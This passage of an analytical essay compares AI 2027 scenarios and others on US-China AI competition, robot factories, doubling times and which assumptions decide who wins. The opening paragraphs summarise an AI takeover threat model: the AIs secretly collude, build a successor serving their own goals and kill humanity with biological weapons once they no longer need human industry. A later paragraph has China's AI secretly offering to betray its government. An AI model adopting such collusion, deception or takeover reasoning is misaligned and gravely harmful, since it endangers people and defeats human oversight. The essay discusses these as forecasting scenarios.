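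By 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insects, and better missiles and interceptors. The countries never use these weapons on each other. Their AIs negotiate a peace treaty and design a joint successor to enforce it, but the successor serves the AIs' own goals. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and kills almost everyone, and drones kill the few survivors.

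The factories matter in this ending because they let the AI operate without human workers. An AI might need few factories to produce a biological weapon, but if it used the weapon too early, nobody would be left to run the power stations and chip plants it depended on. Alexander argues that a hostile AI needs its own industry before it can kill everyone "without the lights going out".

People disagree about how soon AI could manage this. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thinks AI that could run factories, mines and robots with no human help is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. If Lee is right, the AI in the race ending could still do terrible harm, but it would not survive long after winning.

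Cyber operations play a larger part in the slowdown ending. The US government uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain about five times as much computing power as DeepCent. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China has to take against them, slow China's AI research by about 25 percent and later by 40 percent. A 40 percent slowdown would put China almost five months further behind after a year, which is more than the American lead in the race ending. The hacking lengthens the American lead, and the factories and weapons come later.

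The slowdown ending also avoids a war. The new robot army is much smaller than the human armies, though far more advanced. China's AI, which does not share its government's goals, secretly offers to betray that government in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, drones help turn pro-democracy protests in China into a bloodless coup. The United States comes out ahead mainly because its AI, unlike China's, does what people want.

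### Slower factories and a stronger rival

Another scenario from 2025 has AI doing most office work by about 2027, but industry changes much more slowly. In this scenario, AI research still depends on expensive experiments. Robots learn physical jobs only from data collected in homes, warehouses and factories, so AI only about doubles the robot industry's rate of progress. In 2029, one American company sells several hundred thousand household robots but delivers only about 15,000. The zones in *AI 2027*, which make a million robots a month, would produce 15,000 in about 11 hours.

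That slower pace gives rivals time. Chinese AI chips are 12 to 16 months behind Nvidia's in the mid-2020s, and freely available models are never more than a year behind the best ones. American and Chinese hackers can each seriously damage the other country's infrastructure. Neither country turns its AI into a decisive weapon before 2030.

Davidson and MacAskill discussed a different case, in which the country with the second-best AI has the stronger industry. The last row of the table uses the earlier example of an authoritarian state that automates a year late but starts with more industry and reinvests more of its output.

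| Scenario | AI lead | Delay before mass production | Doubling time | Who controls the factories | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2–3 months | About 6 months | Less than a year | AI, with humans nominally in charge | AIs that secretly cooperate, then a biological weapon |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Almost none at first, then a small American lead | About 5 months (projected) | About a year | AI, under a committee of executives and officials | Which country's AI is loyal |
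| Slower robots | About a year or less | Several years | Fast growth from a very small base | Competing companies | Nothing decisive by 2030 |
| Authoritarian rival catches up | 1 year | Not modelled | 20 months for the leader, 12.5 for the rival | National governments | Starting industry and the share reinvested |

The delay before mass production is the assumption that varies most, from months to years. It also has the least evidence, because nobody has observed a superintelligence managing a factory.

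### If AGI comes later

*AI 2027* presented 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that their median estimates were already somewhat later than 2027 when they published. The note covers only the date of AGI, and the economic zones, the million robots a month and the one-year doubling time all stayed in the scenario. The team had also warned from the start that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

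A later date would make the industrial part more believable, because the world would already have more robot factories and parts suppliers. A delay would probably also help China more than the United States. At 2025 rates, China installs about 316,000 more factory robots a year than the United States does, so a three-year delay would add nearly 950,000 to its lead.

### Which assumption changes the winner

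The length of the lead, the rival's industry and the doubling time can all be tested with the same simple growth calculation. Suppose the United States starts automating three months before China and both countries double their output every year. The head start is worth 19 percent more production. But China has about 1.6 times as much manufacturing today, so the United States would still produce only 74 percent as much. Each later row changes one assumption:

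| Assumptions | American production relative to China's | Larger producer |
|---|---|---|
| 3-month lead, 1-year doubling, China starts with 1.6 times as much | 0.74 | China |
| Lead of 1 year | 1.25 | United States |
| Equal industry at the start | 1.19 | United States |
| Output doubles every 3 months | 1.25 | United States |

With one-year doublings, the United States needs a lead of about eight months to match China's production. None of its leads in the race ending is that long by the time the factories start. The calculation understates the US position by ignoring the extra computing power that could run more AI managers and robots, but overstates it by assuming that American factories could convert as quickly as Chinese ones.

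Better weapons could make up for the shortfall in production. Under the square law, a country producing 74 percent as much as its enemy can win a long war if its weapons are more than 1.8 times as good. That is a modest requirement for a superintelligence, but China's AI would reach the same level three months later and could start designing equally good weapons. American factories would have to keep switching to newer designs before China could build its own versions.

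A weapon that could disarm China would make the production figures irrelevant, but the United States would have to build and use it before losing its lead. The AI in the race ending promises its weapons in "a few months", which is about as long as the lead. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the AI thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so it could do 50 years' worth of thinking in three months, but it would still have only three months to build and test the weapons.

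With a lead this short, the winner depends first on whether such a weapon exists. If no such weapon exists, China has the advantage because its industry is larger, unless the lead grows to most of a year or factories double much faster than Binder's figures suggest. Alexander compares having superintelligence to being the only country with nuclear weapons, and thinks China might bomb American data centres rather than accept being three months behind. The American nuclear monopoly was not decisive, even though it lasted four years, 16 times as long as that lead.
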